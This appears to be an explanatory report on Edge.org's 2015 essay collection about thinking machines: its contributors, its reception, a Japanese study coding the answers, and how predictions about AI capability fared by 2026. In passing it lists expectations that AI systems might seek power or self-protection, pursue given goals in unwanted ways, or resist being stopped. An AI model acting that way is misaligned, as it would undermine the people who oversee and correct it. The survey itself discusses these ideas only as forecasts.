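# Edge.org's 2015 question "What do you think about machines that think?": the answers, their reception and how they held up

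## What did Edge ask in 2015, who answered, and how was the collection received?

Edge.org is an online magazine about science and ideas. The New York literary agent John Brockman founded it to continue the Reality Club, an informal group of intellectuals who met, mostly in New York, between 1981 and 1996, according to a study of the 2015 essays by the Japanese policy institute NIRA. The club's plan, as quoted in Digital Science's *Timo Hannay Answers The 2015 Edge Question*, was to put sophisticated minds in a room and "have them ask each other the questions they are asking themselves".

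Once a year until 2018, Brockman sent a single question to his contacts, put their short answers on the site and then turned the answers into a book. Earlier questions included "What is your dangerous idea?" (2006) and "What will change everything?" (2009). He asked authors he represented and other well-known figures in science and technology. Book contracts and donations funded Edge. In 2019 BuzzFeed News reported from Edge's tax filings that foundations linked to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, had given $638,000 of the nearly $857,000 donated between 2001 and 2017, with the last gift in 2015.

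Edge's question for 2015 was also the title of the collected answers, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). By Edge's count, the collection contains 186 responses and 131,500 words. The responses average about 700 words, which is long enough for a claim and an example but rarely for a full argument.

### Why Brockman asked about machines that winter

Artificial intelligence (AI) had been in the news for months. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen once machines surpass people in general intelligence. The entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". On 2 December the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

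According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Hawking made the remark when asked about the new software that helped him speak, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. He thought AI of that sort was useful, but worried that a machine able to match people would redesign itself at an ever faster rate while slow biological evolution held humans back. The article also included the view of Rollo Carpenter, who had made the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter also expected full AI within a few decades, but was betting that it would be a force for good.

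By then Edge had held its own debate. On 14 November 2014 it published *The Myth Of AI*, a long talk in which the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier argued that the alarm was misplaced (Lanier, 2014). He objected to the story that programs are on their way to becoming superior beings, though not to the techniques themselves, and he had worked on face recognition. In his view, the story does practical harm. It leads researchers to promise too much, and when they fail to deliver, funding collapses and careers end. It makes people trust recommendations that nobody can check, since a system that learns from customers it has already steered cannot separate measuring their taste from manipulating it. It also hides the labour of the millions of human translators who supply the fresh examples that translation software depends on. Nobody pays them for these examples, because the software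 seems to work alone.

Lanier offered a thought experiment about the danger itself, in which someone designs a cheap drone that anybody can print and that kills people. He argued that the drones are just as deadly whether disaffected teenagers or an algorithm directs them, so society should worry about the drones, not the algorithm. This argument works only if the algorithm is no more capable than the teenagers. Bostrom was asking about machines that surpass humans, including any humans trying to take the drones away. Lanier replied that no such algorithm existed "for the time being", which is a much weaker claim than the one in his title.

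Eighteen people replied to Lanier on the site, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Sixteen of them went on to answer the annual question, so some of the January essays came from people who had already discussed the subject on Edge. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, later cited the exchange as broadly representative of the case against worrying about AI.

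### What AI could do in 2015, and some terms

The technical reason for the excitement was deep learning, which means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. These networks are programs built from simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Several respondents explained deep learning in their essays, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, later published extracts. In MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, Seth Lloyd of MIT recalls that the neural networks of the 1980s could not reliably tell a scrawled 7 from a scrawled 5. Their builders said at the time, correctly as it turned out, that they only needed much bigger computers and millions of examples instead of thousands.

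Brooks discussed a harder case, a program that by 2014 could correctly label a photograph, in English, as a baby with a stuffed toy. Few specialists would have predicted that five years earlier. But a person who gives the same label also knows a great deal about babies and toys, and the program lacked that knowledge. Brooks complained that onlookers saw how well the program performed and assumed it had a person's competence. Marti Hearst, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point about speech recognition. She wrote that the progress was amazing but came mostly from more data, more storage and faster networks, with little new understanding of language. Brooks wrote that nobody knew whether the approach would reach a dead end.

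It did not, or at least not soon. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Does That Make Them Intelligent?* (Gleick, 2025) traces the idea to 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon tested how much his wife unconsciously knew about the statistics of English. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most such models, in 2017, and OpenAI brought one to the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022.

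A few other terms recur in the essays. Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. The supposed route to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, faster and faster. The phrase comes from I. J. Good, who used it in 1965. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, quoted it in his essay to disagree with the idea.

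Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, broke the process into four steps. A system must be able to run experiments on the world and use them to discover simplifying structures that make hard reasoning tractable. It must then design and build new computing mechanisms and algorithms, and give them the autonomy and resources to repeat the cycle. In 2015 Dietterich knew of no system that had done this. He thought the first three steps were harmless and the fourth was dangerous.

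Value alignment, finally, means making an AI system pursue what people want. Russell's essay explained why this is a problem. AI researchers had always assumed that the engineer specifies the goal and the machine pursues it, and if the result was terrible, they blamed the goal. Russell pointed out that nobody would accept this excuse from a person, and he wanted machines that could learn what is desirable as well as what is true. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote about a form of the same difficulty, which he called the value-loading problem.

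### The prompt and the people

In his prompt, Brockman wrote that philosophers in the 1980s had argued over whether computers could really think or be conscious, while the current discussion was about how to deal with AIs that arguably existed already. He cited Bostrom, Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees on the dangers. He then asked what the machines might think about, whether they would expect civil rights, whether they had feelings, and what sort of government an AI would choose for us.

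He also wrote "Enough already with the science fiction and the movies", naming *Blade Runner*, *2001*, *Her* and *The Matrix* among others, and asked respondents to give Alan Turing a rest too. This was a slightly odd request, since he had just asked whether robots would want the vote. The question also left respondents free to choose between very different tasks. They could say what thinking is, predict what machines would soon do, or say how people ought to feel about it, and only the predictions give a later reader much to check.

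The respondents came from a wide range of fields. Edge's list of contributors includes roughly two dozen physicists and astronomers, two of them Nobel laureates (Frank Wilczek and John Mather), and many psychologists and neuroscientists. It also includes philosophers, biologists, anthropologists, economists and journalists, a classicist, the musician Brian Eno, the playwright Richard Foreman and the novelist Douglas Coupland. Norvig came from the AI industry, as did Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the three founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought the year before.

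MIRI counted 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers, about one in six. Some of them worked far from deep learning, on subjects such as security or human–computer interaction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known leaders of the deep learning revival, are not on Edge's list, nor are Hawking, Musk and Lanier. MIRI fairly added that computer scientists are not the only people with relevant expertise, since psychology and economics also bear on the subject.

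Contributors did not see each other's answers before submitting their own, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2015) mentioned in *Edge Essay* when he reposted his. So where many essays agree, the contributors did not copy from the finished collection. Their answers were still not independent, because they were given the same prompt, had read the same headlines, and in many cases knew each other through Edge.

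### How many answers were there?

Sources disagree about the number of answers, mostly because writers counted different things. Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects*, an early notice, gives 182 in its text and 186 in the link at the end, perhaps because a few essays arrived late. Edge's heading gives 186, but the list beneath it has 187 entries. The last entry is Katinka Matson, Edge's co-founder and Brockman's wife. She is probably listed for her picture of a dahlia at the top of the page, since she does not appear in the book's contents.

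NIRA's figure of 192 is a count of people. Three essays had two authors each and the DeepMind founders' essay had three, which adds five names to the 187 entries. There are therefore 186 essays by 191 people, and Matson brings the total to 192. The publisher's "more than 175" is correct but less precise.

### The book

Harper Perennial, a paperback imprint of HarperCollins, published the collection on 6 October 2015 as *What to Think About Machines That Think*. The Harper Library Book Club lists it at 576 pages and $17.99. A German translation followed in 2017.

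Many essay titles changed between the website and the book. Omohundro's "2014—A Turning Point for AI and Robotics", for instance, became "A Turning Point in Artificial Intelligence". The order also changed. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, comes first online. According to the contents a reader typed out for Goodreads' page *What to Think about Machines That Think*, the book opens with the roboticist Murray Shanahan on consciousness, followed by Pinker and Rees, and closes with an "Envoi" by the DeepMind founders. The essays are not grouped into thematic sections.

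### What reviewers and readers made of it

Newspapers abroad took up the essays within days. According to Edge's own file of press cuttings, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in Munich ran answers from nine respondents over three days from 16 January. *El Mundo* in Madrid ran four on 18 January (Bostrom, Wilczek, Pinker and the philosopher Daniel Dennett), and *La Nación* in Buenos Aires printed six a week later. Some of this attention came through contributors to the collection. Andrian Kreye, an editor at the *Süddeutsche*, was one of them. Three others, Gopnik, the astrophysicist Mario Livio and the internet researcher Sheizaf Rafaeli, recommended the collection in their own articles. Gopnik disclosed in hers that Brockman was her agent.

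The warmest review of the book also came from a contributor. Maria Popova, who disclosed her role, called the book "immeasurably stimulating" in *What to Think About Machines That Think*, published on her site Brain Pickings (now The Marginalian). The publisher used the line as a blurb and credited only the site. Her review is still a useful guide to what the essays have in common. She noticed that many of them treat AI as something people already live with, and that many ask where machine thought ends and human thought begins.

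Kirkus Reviews' *What to Think About Machines That Think* was also favourable. The reviewer wrote that every contributor knows that humans can already make a thinking machine in less than a year (presumably a baby), and that since this process obeys the laws of nature, a thinking computer must be possible too. Plenty of respondents did reason this way, but not all. In *Machines (Humanly Constructed Artifacts) Cannot Think*, the psychologist Arnold Trehub (2015) argued that machines cannot think because they have no point of view. A machine manipulates symbols, and the people who read the output supply what the symbols refer to.

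The biologist Stuart Kauffman (2015), in *Machines That Think?*, answered his own question with "NUTS". He argued that a Turing machine, the idealised step-by-step computer, handles symbols without meaning and cannot make free choices, whereas a human mind perhaps can, through quantum effects in the brain. His argument relies on speculative physics, and strictly it rules out only Turing machines. Trehub's argument covers anything that people build, so his essay alone is enough to show that the word "every" is wrong.

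The Kirkus reviewer also wrote that nobody in the book predicts Armageddon. That is closer to the truth, but it makes the collection sound calmer than it is. Russell, for example, warned of "perhaps even species-ending problems" if machines more capable than people had the wrong values, though he did not predict that such problems would occur.

MIRI's digest, published that November, was more a reading list than a review. It excerpted the 32 essays by computer specialists, focusing on what AIs would want and how things might turn out. MIRI disclosed its own interest in the collection. Its advisers had written three of the 32 essays, and Yudkowsky, who was on its staff, had written another.

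The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote the most pointed review, though he admitted he had read only a minority of the pieces. He compared the book to a poetry collection because he kept hurrying to the next piece before digesting the last. He praised Yudkowsky, whom he quoted at length, and liked the physicist Max Tegmark's list of common mistakes about AI. Dennett disappointed him by likening the singularity, the supposed moment when AI overtakes its makers and takes control, to an urban legend and then moving on to a different worry without arguing the point. Häggström saw this as typical and complained that people who dismiss an intelligence explosion hardly ever get beyond slogans.

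He was right about Dennett's essay, but the wider charge is too harsh on the book, because other essays in it do make arguments. Norvig pointed out that some problems need so much computation that extra cleverness does not help. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld observed that exponential growth in a technology usually levels off into an S-shaped curve. Either man may be wrong about AI.

Ordinary readers were less enthusiastic than professional reviewers. The book's 569 ratings on Goodreads average about 3.4 stars out of 5, and the most common score is three. Some readers loved the variety and read an essay a night, but the usual complaint was repetition. One admirer of the series began to skim after a third of the book, having found about a dozen new ideas, and thought the question was too narrow. Another objected that, a few experts aside, the essays read like "laypeople mouthing off". A third,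 who thought it the worst Edge book he had read, said most contributors either defined thinking narrowly and concluded that machines don't do it, or defined it broadly and concluded that they do. He added that too many of the rest asserted, without evidence, what would or would not be possible in future.

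## What did the respondents say, and which of their claims can be checked?

One Goodreads reader complained that most contributors had simply picked a definition of thinking. Kumon and Hagi (2016), two researchers at NIRA, went through the answers more systematically in *AIをどう見るか* ("How to See AI"), classifying the views of all 192 people on Edge's list.

### NIRA's count

The research team divided up the essays, read them, and classified each one on four scales, with four categories per scale. They settled the final classification over several meetings. Kumon and Hagi acknowledge that the team did not check it with the respondents.

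The first scale covers the kind of AI a respondent had in mind. "Weak" AI is good at particular functions such as calculation or classification, "strong" AI has general abilities at human level, and "super" AI exceeds people and might even have free will. The other scales cover whether such AI will be achieved, what it will do to society and how people should respond. Each scale has an "other" category, which includes essays that do not address that scale's question.

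| Scale | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Strong 37%, weak 26%, super 15%, other 23% |
| Will it be achieved? | Yes 56%, no 17%, neutral 16%, other 11% |
| Effect on society | Optimistic 35%, neutral 24%, pessimistic 13%, the rest other |
| What to do | Promote 34%, be cautious 31%, the rest resist or other |

Respondents with two professions or two opinions count twice, so these are shares of 219 entries. Only 23 are for AI specialists, compared with 76 for natural scientists and 68 for scholars in the humanities and social sciences.

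There was hardly a typical respondent. On the individual scales, respondents most often pictured strong AI, expected it to arrive, felt optimistic and wanted to promote it. But when Kumon and Hagi looked at which answers went together, the most common combination began with weak AI (19 entries), and the strong AI version came second (16). The six most common combinations covered only 59 entries, or 27%.

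The respondents who pictured the most powerful machines were also the most cautious. Among entries about super AI, 44% favoured caution, and the most common view of its effects was neutral. Among entries about weak AI, 42% were optimistic. AI specialists and technology executives tended to picture stronger AI than others and to be more positive about it. Kumon and Hagi suggest that people with a business interest in AI have high hopes for it.

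The 56% who said yes had different kinds of machine in mind, so their answers don't amount to a majority forecast. Someone who thought of AI as face recognition was describing technology that already existed in 2015, while someone who expected superintelligence was making a bold prediction.

Coding the answers also loses their tone. Pinker joked that human-level AI was "the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been". Kumon and Hagi's appendix gives 15 to 25 years as his estimate and lists him among those who expected strong AI. But Pinker thought that a machine could in principle match the human mind and that none probably ever would, because nobody would have a lasting economic reason to build one.

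Where an essay did not address a scale, the coders inferred a category from the essay as a whole. Their appendix leaves Shanahan's view on whether AI will be achieved blank but still puts him in a group that said yes, although his essay begins "Just suppose". The study is therefore decent evidence of the collection's mood, with optimists outnumbering pessimists by more than two to one, but weak evidence of what anyone predicted. Kumon and Hagi did not think the majority should decide policy. They noted that Bostrom, Rees, Tegmark and others who urged caution were a minority, but argued that their view deserved weight because AI's effects could be irreversible.

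### Answers that depend on the word "think"

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky joked in a one-line answer that what he thinks about machines that think depends on "who that person is". Several other respondents seriously held that people are thinking machines. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, described himself as a machine that thinks. The physicist Sean Carroll counted people as machines produced by natural selection, and the geneticist George Church took a similar view. If they are right, thinking machines have existed for as long as people have, whatever future computers can do.

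Other respondents agreed about what computers do but disagreed about whether to call it thinking. Hannay (2015) observed in *Don't Just Think, Feel* that if thinking means gathering, processing and acting on information, then thinking machines have already overrun the planet, starting with thermostats. Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer, wrote: "Machines don't think. They approximate functions." A calculator's square-root button turns 9 into 3, and for Kosko, a neural network that turns a picture into a 1 if your face is in it and a 0 if it is not does the same sort of thing with far more arithmetic. Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist who works on semantics, called the whole issue "merely a matter of semantics".

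The psychologist Matthew Lieberman drew a more useful distinction, between thinking as seen from outside and thinking as an experience. To an outsider, thinking is any process that turns informational inputs into useful outputs, a definition that covers Pascal's mechanical calculator of the 1640s and even the kidneys. Each person knows the experience of thinking only in their own case. Lieberman was sure that machines would do more and more of what an outsider would call thinking, but he was not at all confident that they would ever experience it. Trehub's argument that a machine has no point of view is best read as a claim about experience too, so a better machine does not refute it.

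The biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch pointed to a physical difference between living cells and silicon chips. Cells rearrange their own molecules in response to events, and a neuron changes its form as an animal learns, while the circuits in a chip stay as they are. Fitch called this capacity "nano-intentionality" and argued that without it a computer's symbols have only the meaning people give them. The physical difference is real, but it is much less clear that thought depends on it, since a computer can also learn, by changing the numbers in its memory. Fitch accepted that the philosophical significance of the difference was open to debate.

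The psychologist Tania Lombrozo thought people were too quick to use themselves as the standard for thinking. Psychologists had needed to stop treating Western adults as the model for all human thought, and then to take infants and animals seriously. In NHPR's *Is There Something Uncanny About Machines That Can Think?* (2015), she summed up her essay as a warning against being "chauvinists" about thinking. She warned equally against the opposite mistake of taking a 1990s laptop, with no feelings and no need of company, as the model of pure thought.

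The art historian Maximilian Schich repeated a remark by the computer scientist Danny Hillis that people stop regarding a task as thinking once machines can do it. Anyone who does this can keep saying that machines do not think, whatever the machines do, which makes the claim hard to check.

### A thinking machine made of people

A smaller group thought that people were looking for the thinking machine in the wrong place. The musician Brian Eno described a morning at his country cottage when he turned on the heating, made porridge, listened to the news and booked a train, understanding almost nothing about how any of it worked. This did not worry him, because he had faith in "the vast supercomputer I'm permanently plugged into", meaning global civilisation. On this view, people have lived happily with artificial intelligence for thousands of years, and the digital computer is its latest addition.

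César Hidalgo, a physicist by training who worked at the MIT Media Lab, went further and denied that individual people think. He argued that a woman born alone in empty space would have nothing to think about and no language, because no individual invents language. He concluded that thinking, in the large sense, belongs to the systems that people and machines are part of.

According to Kumon and Hagi's summary, Alex Pentland, also at MIT, wrote that a global AI made of networked sensors and output devices already existed in an early form, and that the task was to control it and share access fairly. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly asked in his title whether people are the microbiome of a silicon AI, and Hearst called her version of the networked mind "eGaia".

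The science writer Matt Ridley came closest to a forecast. He pointed out that making a pencil takes thousands of people, none of whom knows how to make one, and argued that machine intelligence would likewise matter most when shared among many machines. He suggested that blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, might lead to its most radical forms. That suggestion looks poor now because the striking advances came from large neural networks. But his emphasis on pooled knowledge was sound, since large language models learned from text written by millions of people.

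These essays are mostly redescriptions. Eno's is a good one because it reminds people alarmed by incomprehensible machines that they already depend on many things they do not understand. But it is hard to imagine a discovery that would disprove his description of global civilisation as an intelligence.

### Consciousness, selves and suffering

Shanahan, in *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether a machine with human-level intelligence would have to be conscious. He first divided consciousness into awareness of the world, a sense of purpose, self-awareness and a capacity to suffer. People have all of these together, but a machine might have some without the others.

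Shanahan argued that human-level intelligence requires awareness of the world, because it requires language and people use language chiefly to talk about the world. The capacity to suffer did not seem necessary to him, since he could easily imagine a machine doing all the intellectual work of a person "coldly and without feeling". But a human-level AI would presumably have a complicated set of goals, and he did not know whether being thwarted at every turn would count as suffering. He suspected that people would learn how to answer this only once they lived with such machines, when it might be too late to decide not to make them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger raised a related worry in his title, "What If They Need to Suffer?"

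The computer scientist David Gelernter was certain that computers would never think. He argued that happiness is a physical state of a person, just as being fried is a physical state of a potato. Computers produce only information, so they can produce neither happiness nor a french fry. A mind needs feeling as well as reasoning, so in his view a computer cannot have one.

When Gelernter moves from potatoes to happiness, he assumes that the right pattern of activity in a computer would not amount to feeling. That is the point in dispute, since a running computer is a physical object in a physical state. The historian of ideas Noga Arikha reached a similar view by considering the body. She thought that emotions, hormones and a sense of one's own limbs inform human thinking, and she did not believe that engineers could reproduce all this.

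The psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin asked whether machines could develop selves. They reasoned carefully, but from conditions that did not exist, supposing that machines might one day control their own supplies of electricity and bandwidth and compete for them. Machines that cooperated would do best, so they might benefit from something like a social self, as human ancestors did. But machines could read each other's contents directly, and machines that shared everything would hardly be separate individuals. Tracy and Laurin therefore expected any machine self to be collective, rather like an ant colony. They hoped such a self might bring some empathy for humans.

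As a test for consciousness, Pinker imagined a robot programmed to monitor itself and pose scientific questions. If it asked, unprompted, why it had subjective experiences, he would take seriously the idea that complex systems of this kind have them. The test was reasonable in 2015, but it works badly for large language models because they learn from the writings of people who have asked that question for centuries. The philosopher Eduardo Salcedo-Albarán had already noted that any software can say the words "I am conscious".

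Theories of consciousness do not settle the matter, because they use different criteria. Some advocates of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, conclude that human-level AI on conventional hardware could not be conscious. Functionalists hold that the right organisation is enough, whatever the material. In April of the same year, Shanahan (2015) challenged the first group in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, using versions of a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts that do the same job. The person behaves as before throughout, so at what point would consciousness disappear? Shanahan neither rejected integrated information theory outright nor championed functionalism.

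Ten years later, people were still discussing how to tell whether an AI is conscious. Johnathan Bi (2025) introduced an interview with Shanahan with that question and promised a systematic proposal for checking. At the end of 2026, supporters of the rival theories still had no test they all accepted, so this report does not score claims that machines are conscious or that they cannot be.

### What makes a claim possible to score

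An expectation is included here only if several essays share it and some possible result would count against it. The verdict can be that it held up, held up in part, failed or is still open. That verdict depends a lot on how the expectation is worded.

A prediction that something will never happen is disproved by the first clear counterexample. The journalist Andrian Kreye took that risk when he wrote that no computer would ever replace a scientist, an artist or an innovator. The neuroscientist Sam Harris expected people to build superhuman machines one day unless some catastrophe came first. He set no deadline, so his prediction could still come true even if nobody had built them by 2026. The oceanographer Bruce Parker often wrote that something "may never" happen, a claim that no outcome could disprove.

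Predictions that thinking machines would not arrive soon can be checked against the date or obstacle the respondent named. The physicist Anthony Aguirre gave general-purpose AI about a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and 10% within thirty. He defined it as a system that forms abstract concepts from experience, reasons and plans with them, and acts on the results. An early arrival would be strong evidence against his odds, though it would not strictly refute them. The psychologist Gary Marcus named obstacles instead. He wrote, for example, that no open-ended AI system could work out how to pass an eighth-grade science exam, a claim readers can check without deciding what thinking is.

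Some claims can be checked only in part. Mary Catherine Bateson, an anthropologist, wrote that people cannot expect computers to make aesthetic judgments or show compassion or imagination, because these capacities remain mysterious in humans. People can test whether a machine judges pictures well, but not yet whether it feels compassion. Her reason is also weaker than it looks, because deep learning systems learn from examples, without anyone first having to explain the skill.

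The physicist Freeman Dyson answered in two short paragraphs. He wrote, "I do not believe that machines that think exist", and thought they were unlikely to exist "in the foreseeable future". He added that his thoughts on the question were irrelevant if he was wrong, as he said he often was, and that the question itself was irrelevant if he was right.

Even the part about 2015 cannot be marked right or wrong, because Dyson did not define "think". It was false when he wrote it by Hannay's broad definition, but by Trehub's it was true and will stay true. Dyson also gave no date, and the foreseeable future might mean five years or fifty. If a critic now points to a machine that holds conversations and writes essays, a defender of Dyson can reply, consistently with the essay, that this is not thinking, that 2026 was beyond the foreseeable future, or that unlikely things sometimes happen.

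His conclusion does not follow either, because it may still be worth preparing for thinking machines that are a long way off. Yudkowsky makes this point in his essay with an example he credits to Russell. If an advanced alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in sixty years, nobody would say that sixty years is a long time, especially not people with children.

### The ten expectations

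The following expectations are specific enough to score. The first four concern capability and timing, and the other six concern danger, control and work. Some of them conflict because the respondents disagreed.

1. Human-level AI is not close and will take a generation or more.
2. More data and faster computers will not be enough to give machines common sense or a real command of language.
3. Machines will not produce original art, ideas or discoveries.
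4. AI systems will write and improve AI software, and so speed up the progress of AI.
5. AI systems will not try to protect themselves or gain power unless people deliberately build in such a drive.
6. AI systems will pursue the goals people give them in ways that those people did not want.
7. Engineers will add adequate safeguards as they go, and people will be able to stop a machine that misbehaves.
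8. People will hand important decisions to systems that nobody fully understands, and will rely on them too much.
9. Competition between companies and between states will push AI into use faster than is safe.
10. Machines will take over a large share of paid work, including office work.

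## Were they right about what machines could do, and how soon?

### Expectation 1: human-level AI is a generation or more away

DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, had reason to promote their field in 2015, but in their Edge essay they disagreed with people who predicted that human-level AI was just around the corner. "It's not," they wrote. They thought the remaining technical problems were solvable, but only by "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power. They gave no date, but a generation of 25 or 30 years would put human-level AI in the early 2040s.

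Marcus (2015), in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, agreed that thinking machines were a long way off and was harsher about the progress so far. He saw no obstacle in principle, since "carbon isn't magical". But he thought general AI had made "scarcely more than linear progress" in fifty years, while narrow applications such as chess had improved exponentially.

The astrophysicist John Mather took the other side in *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride* (2015). He predicted that true general AI would arrive "fairly soon", because no known law of nature forbids it and the world was investing trillions of dollars in electronic hardware. He conceded to the experts that nobody understood intelligence well enough to build it, but replied that a set of 46 chromosomes directs the construction of a brain without understanding intelligence either. This was a better argument than it may have seemed,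 because engineers have since built large language models without understanding in any detail how they work.

The sceptics of 2015 could point to many earlier AI forecasts that had been too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicting in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took forty. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level machines within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that, which is the only one of the three answers that can still be right.

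Researchers in the 2010s were not expecting it soon either. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by between 2040 and 2050. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. The DeepMind founders' "generation" was on the optimistic side for their profession, though it sounds cautious now. In a larger survey by Grace's team in 2023, the even-odds date had moved up to 2047.

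One useful measure of what machines could do by the end of 2026 is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counts how often the agents' work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Despite this large gain, the model still fell short of the professionals on most projects, so it is hard to say that it can do roughly everything people can do with their minds.

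Machines also lag at physical work. Brooks complained in 2015 that an algorithm able to label a photograph of a baby was useless for telling a robot where to reach to change the baby's diaper. In November 2026, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model not designed mainly to move robots, but it is not reliable enough for looking after a baby.

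The founders now give shorter estimates. Hassabis said five to ten years in 2025. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he put even odds on 2028, a date he had first given publicly before the Edge essay. Either the "generation" in the 2015 essay was a compromise with his co-authors or he meant a short one.

It is too early to judge this expectation. The people who said in 2015 that human-level AI was not imminent were right. But a generation from 2015 won't be over for well over a decade, and the trend since 2025 makes it hard to be confident that human-level AI will take that long. Marcus has adjusted his view less than most. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he was still writing that human-level AI was "light-years away", in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*.

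### Expectation 2: data and faster computers will not be enough

Several respondents looked closely at deep learning and found it conceptually limited. When Lloyd first heard the name, he hoped machines would reveal something about truth, beauty and love, and he was disappointed to learn that "deep" referred to the number of layers in the network. He called the method broad in information but "conceptually shallow".

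Kosko (2015), in *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, gave the most technical version. He discussed the two most popular algorithms of the day. K-means clustering, which dates from the 1960s, sorts unlabelled data into groups. Backpropagation, which dates from the 1970s or earlier, trains a neural network on labelled examples by adjusting its connections slightly after each error. Kosko pointed out that both are special cases of a standard statistical procedure that climbs "a hill of probability" in small steps and usually stops at the top of the nearest hill. Only the speed of the computers had changed. He expected the results to look more and more impressive, but thought they would involve no more thinking than adding up some sums and picking the largest.

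Gershenfeld (2015), in *Yes, But*, expected progress in AI to slow. He thought technologies follow an S-shaped curve, and that their growth usually begins to level off just as it starts to look like a revolution. He thought AI had already reached that point.

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, was more careful about the future than the other three. He attributed deep learning's progress to real scientific innovations as well as bigger computers. But he objected that the network in the baby example might have learned to detect patches resembling eyes and feet without learning how they fit together, so a grotesque collage of baby parts could fool it. He said nobody knew how hard this would be to fix.

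All four were on MIRI's list of computer specialists, but so was the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Researchers in the 1980s had wondered how much neural networks would improve with size. Thirty years later, after a millionfold increase in computing power, they knew that larger networks performed much better. "It is rare for any algorithm to scale this well," wrote Sejnowski (2015) in *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter*, and he took this as a sign that such networks might soon solve harder problems. Unlike Gershenfeld, who relied on a rule about technologies in general, Sejnowski had evidence about neural networks in particular.

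Sejnowski was right. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that the figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These are largely software tasks, so the results are little guide to how models would do at other work, such as plumbing or diplomacy. The curve will presumably bend one day, but it had not done so eleven years after Gershenfeld thought it was about to.

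Marcus's answer is easier to check than the others because he named tests, including the eighth-grade science exam and an essay good enough to pass a freshman composition class. In 2019 Peter Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI reported that their system Aristo scored over 90% on the multiple-choice part of New York's eighth-grade exam, leaving out questions with diagrams. A defender of Marcus could fairly object that Aristo was built for such exams. But later chatbots, which weren't built for them, pass the exam and write the freshman essay too.

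He also thought that the assistants on 2015 smartphones were only modestly better than ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have since tested ELIZA alongside OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In their study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people held five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then said which was which. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, and ELIZA 23%. Bergen had also answered the Edge question.

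GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who knows internet slang. This is a weakness in the test, because a persona lowers the judges' expectations. In 2014 a program reportedly passed a Turing test by posing as a thirteen-year-old boy. Bass (2015), in *Thinking About Thinking Machines*, thought that age was about right, given what machines were thinking about. But a persona isn't enough to pass, since most people would notice within five minutes that ELIZA was a machine, whatever character it played.

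People who understood the technology well misjudged it because they described its parts correctly, then assumed that the whole could do no more than the description suggested. Kosko was right that old algorithms would keep running on faster computers, since backpropagation still trains the largest language models. These models also work by doing arithmetic, but that doesn't mean they will be bad at language, just as the chemistry of neurons doesn't mean that people will be.

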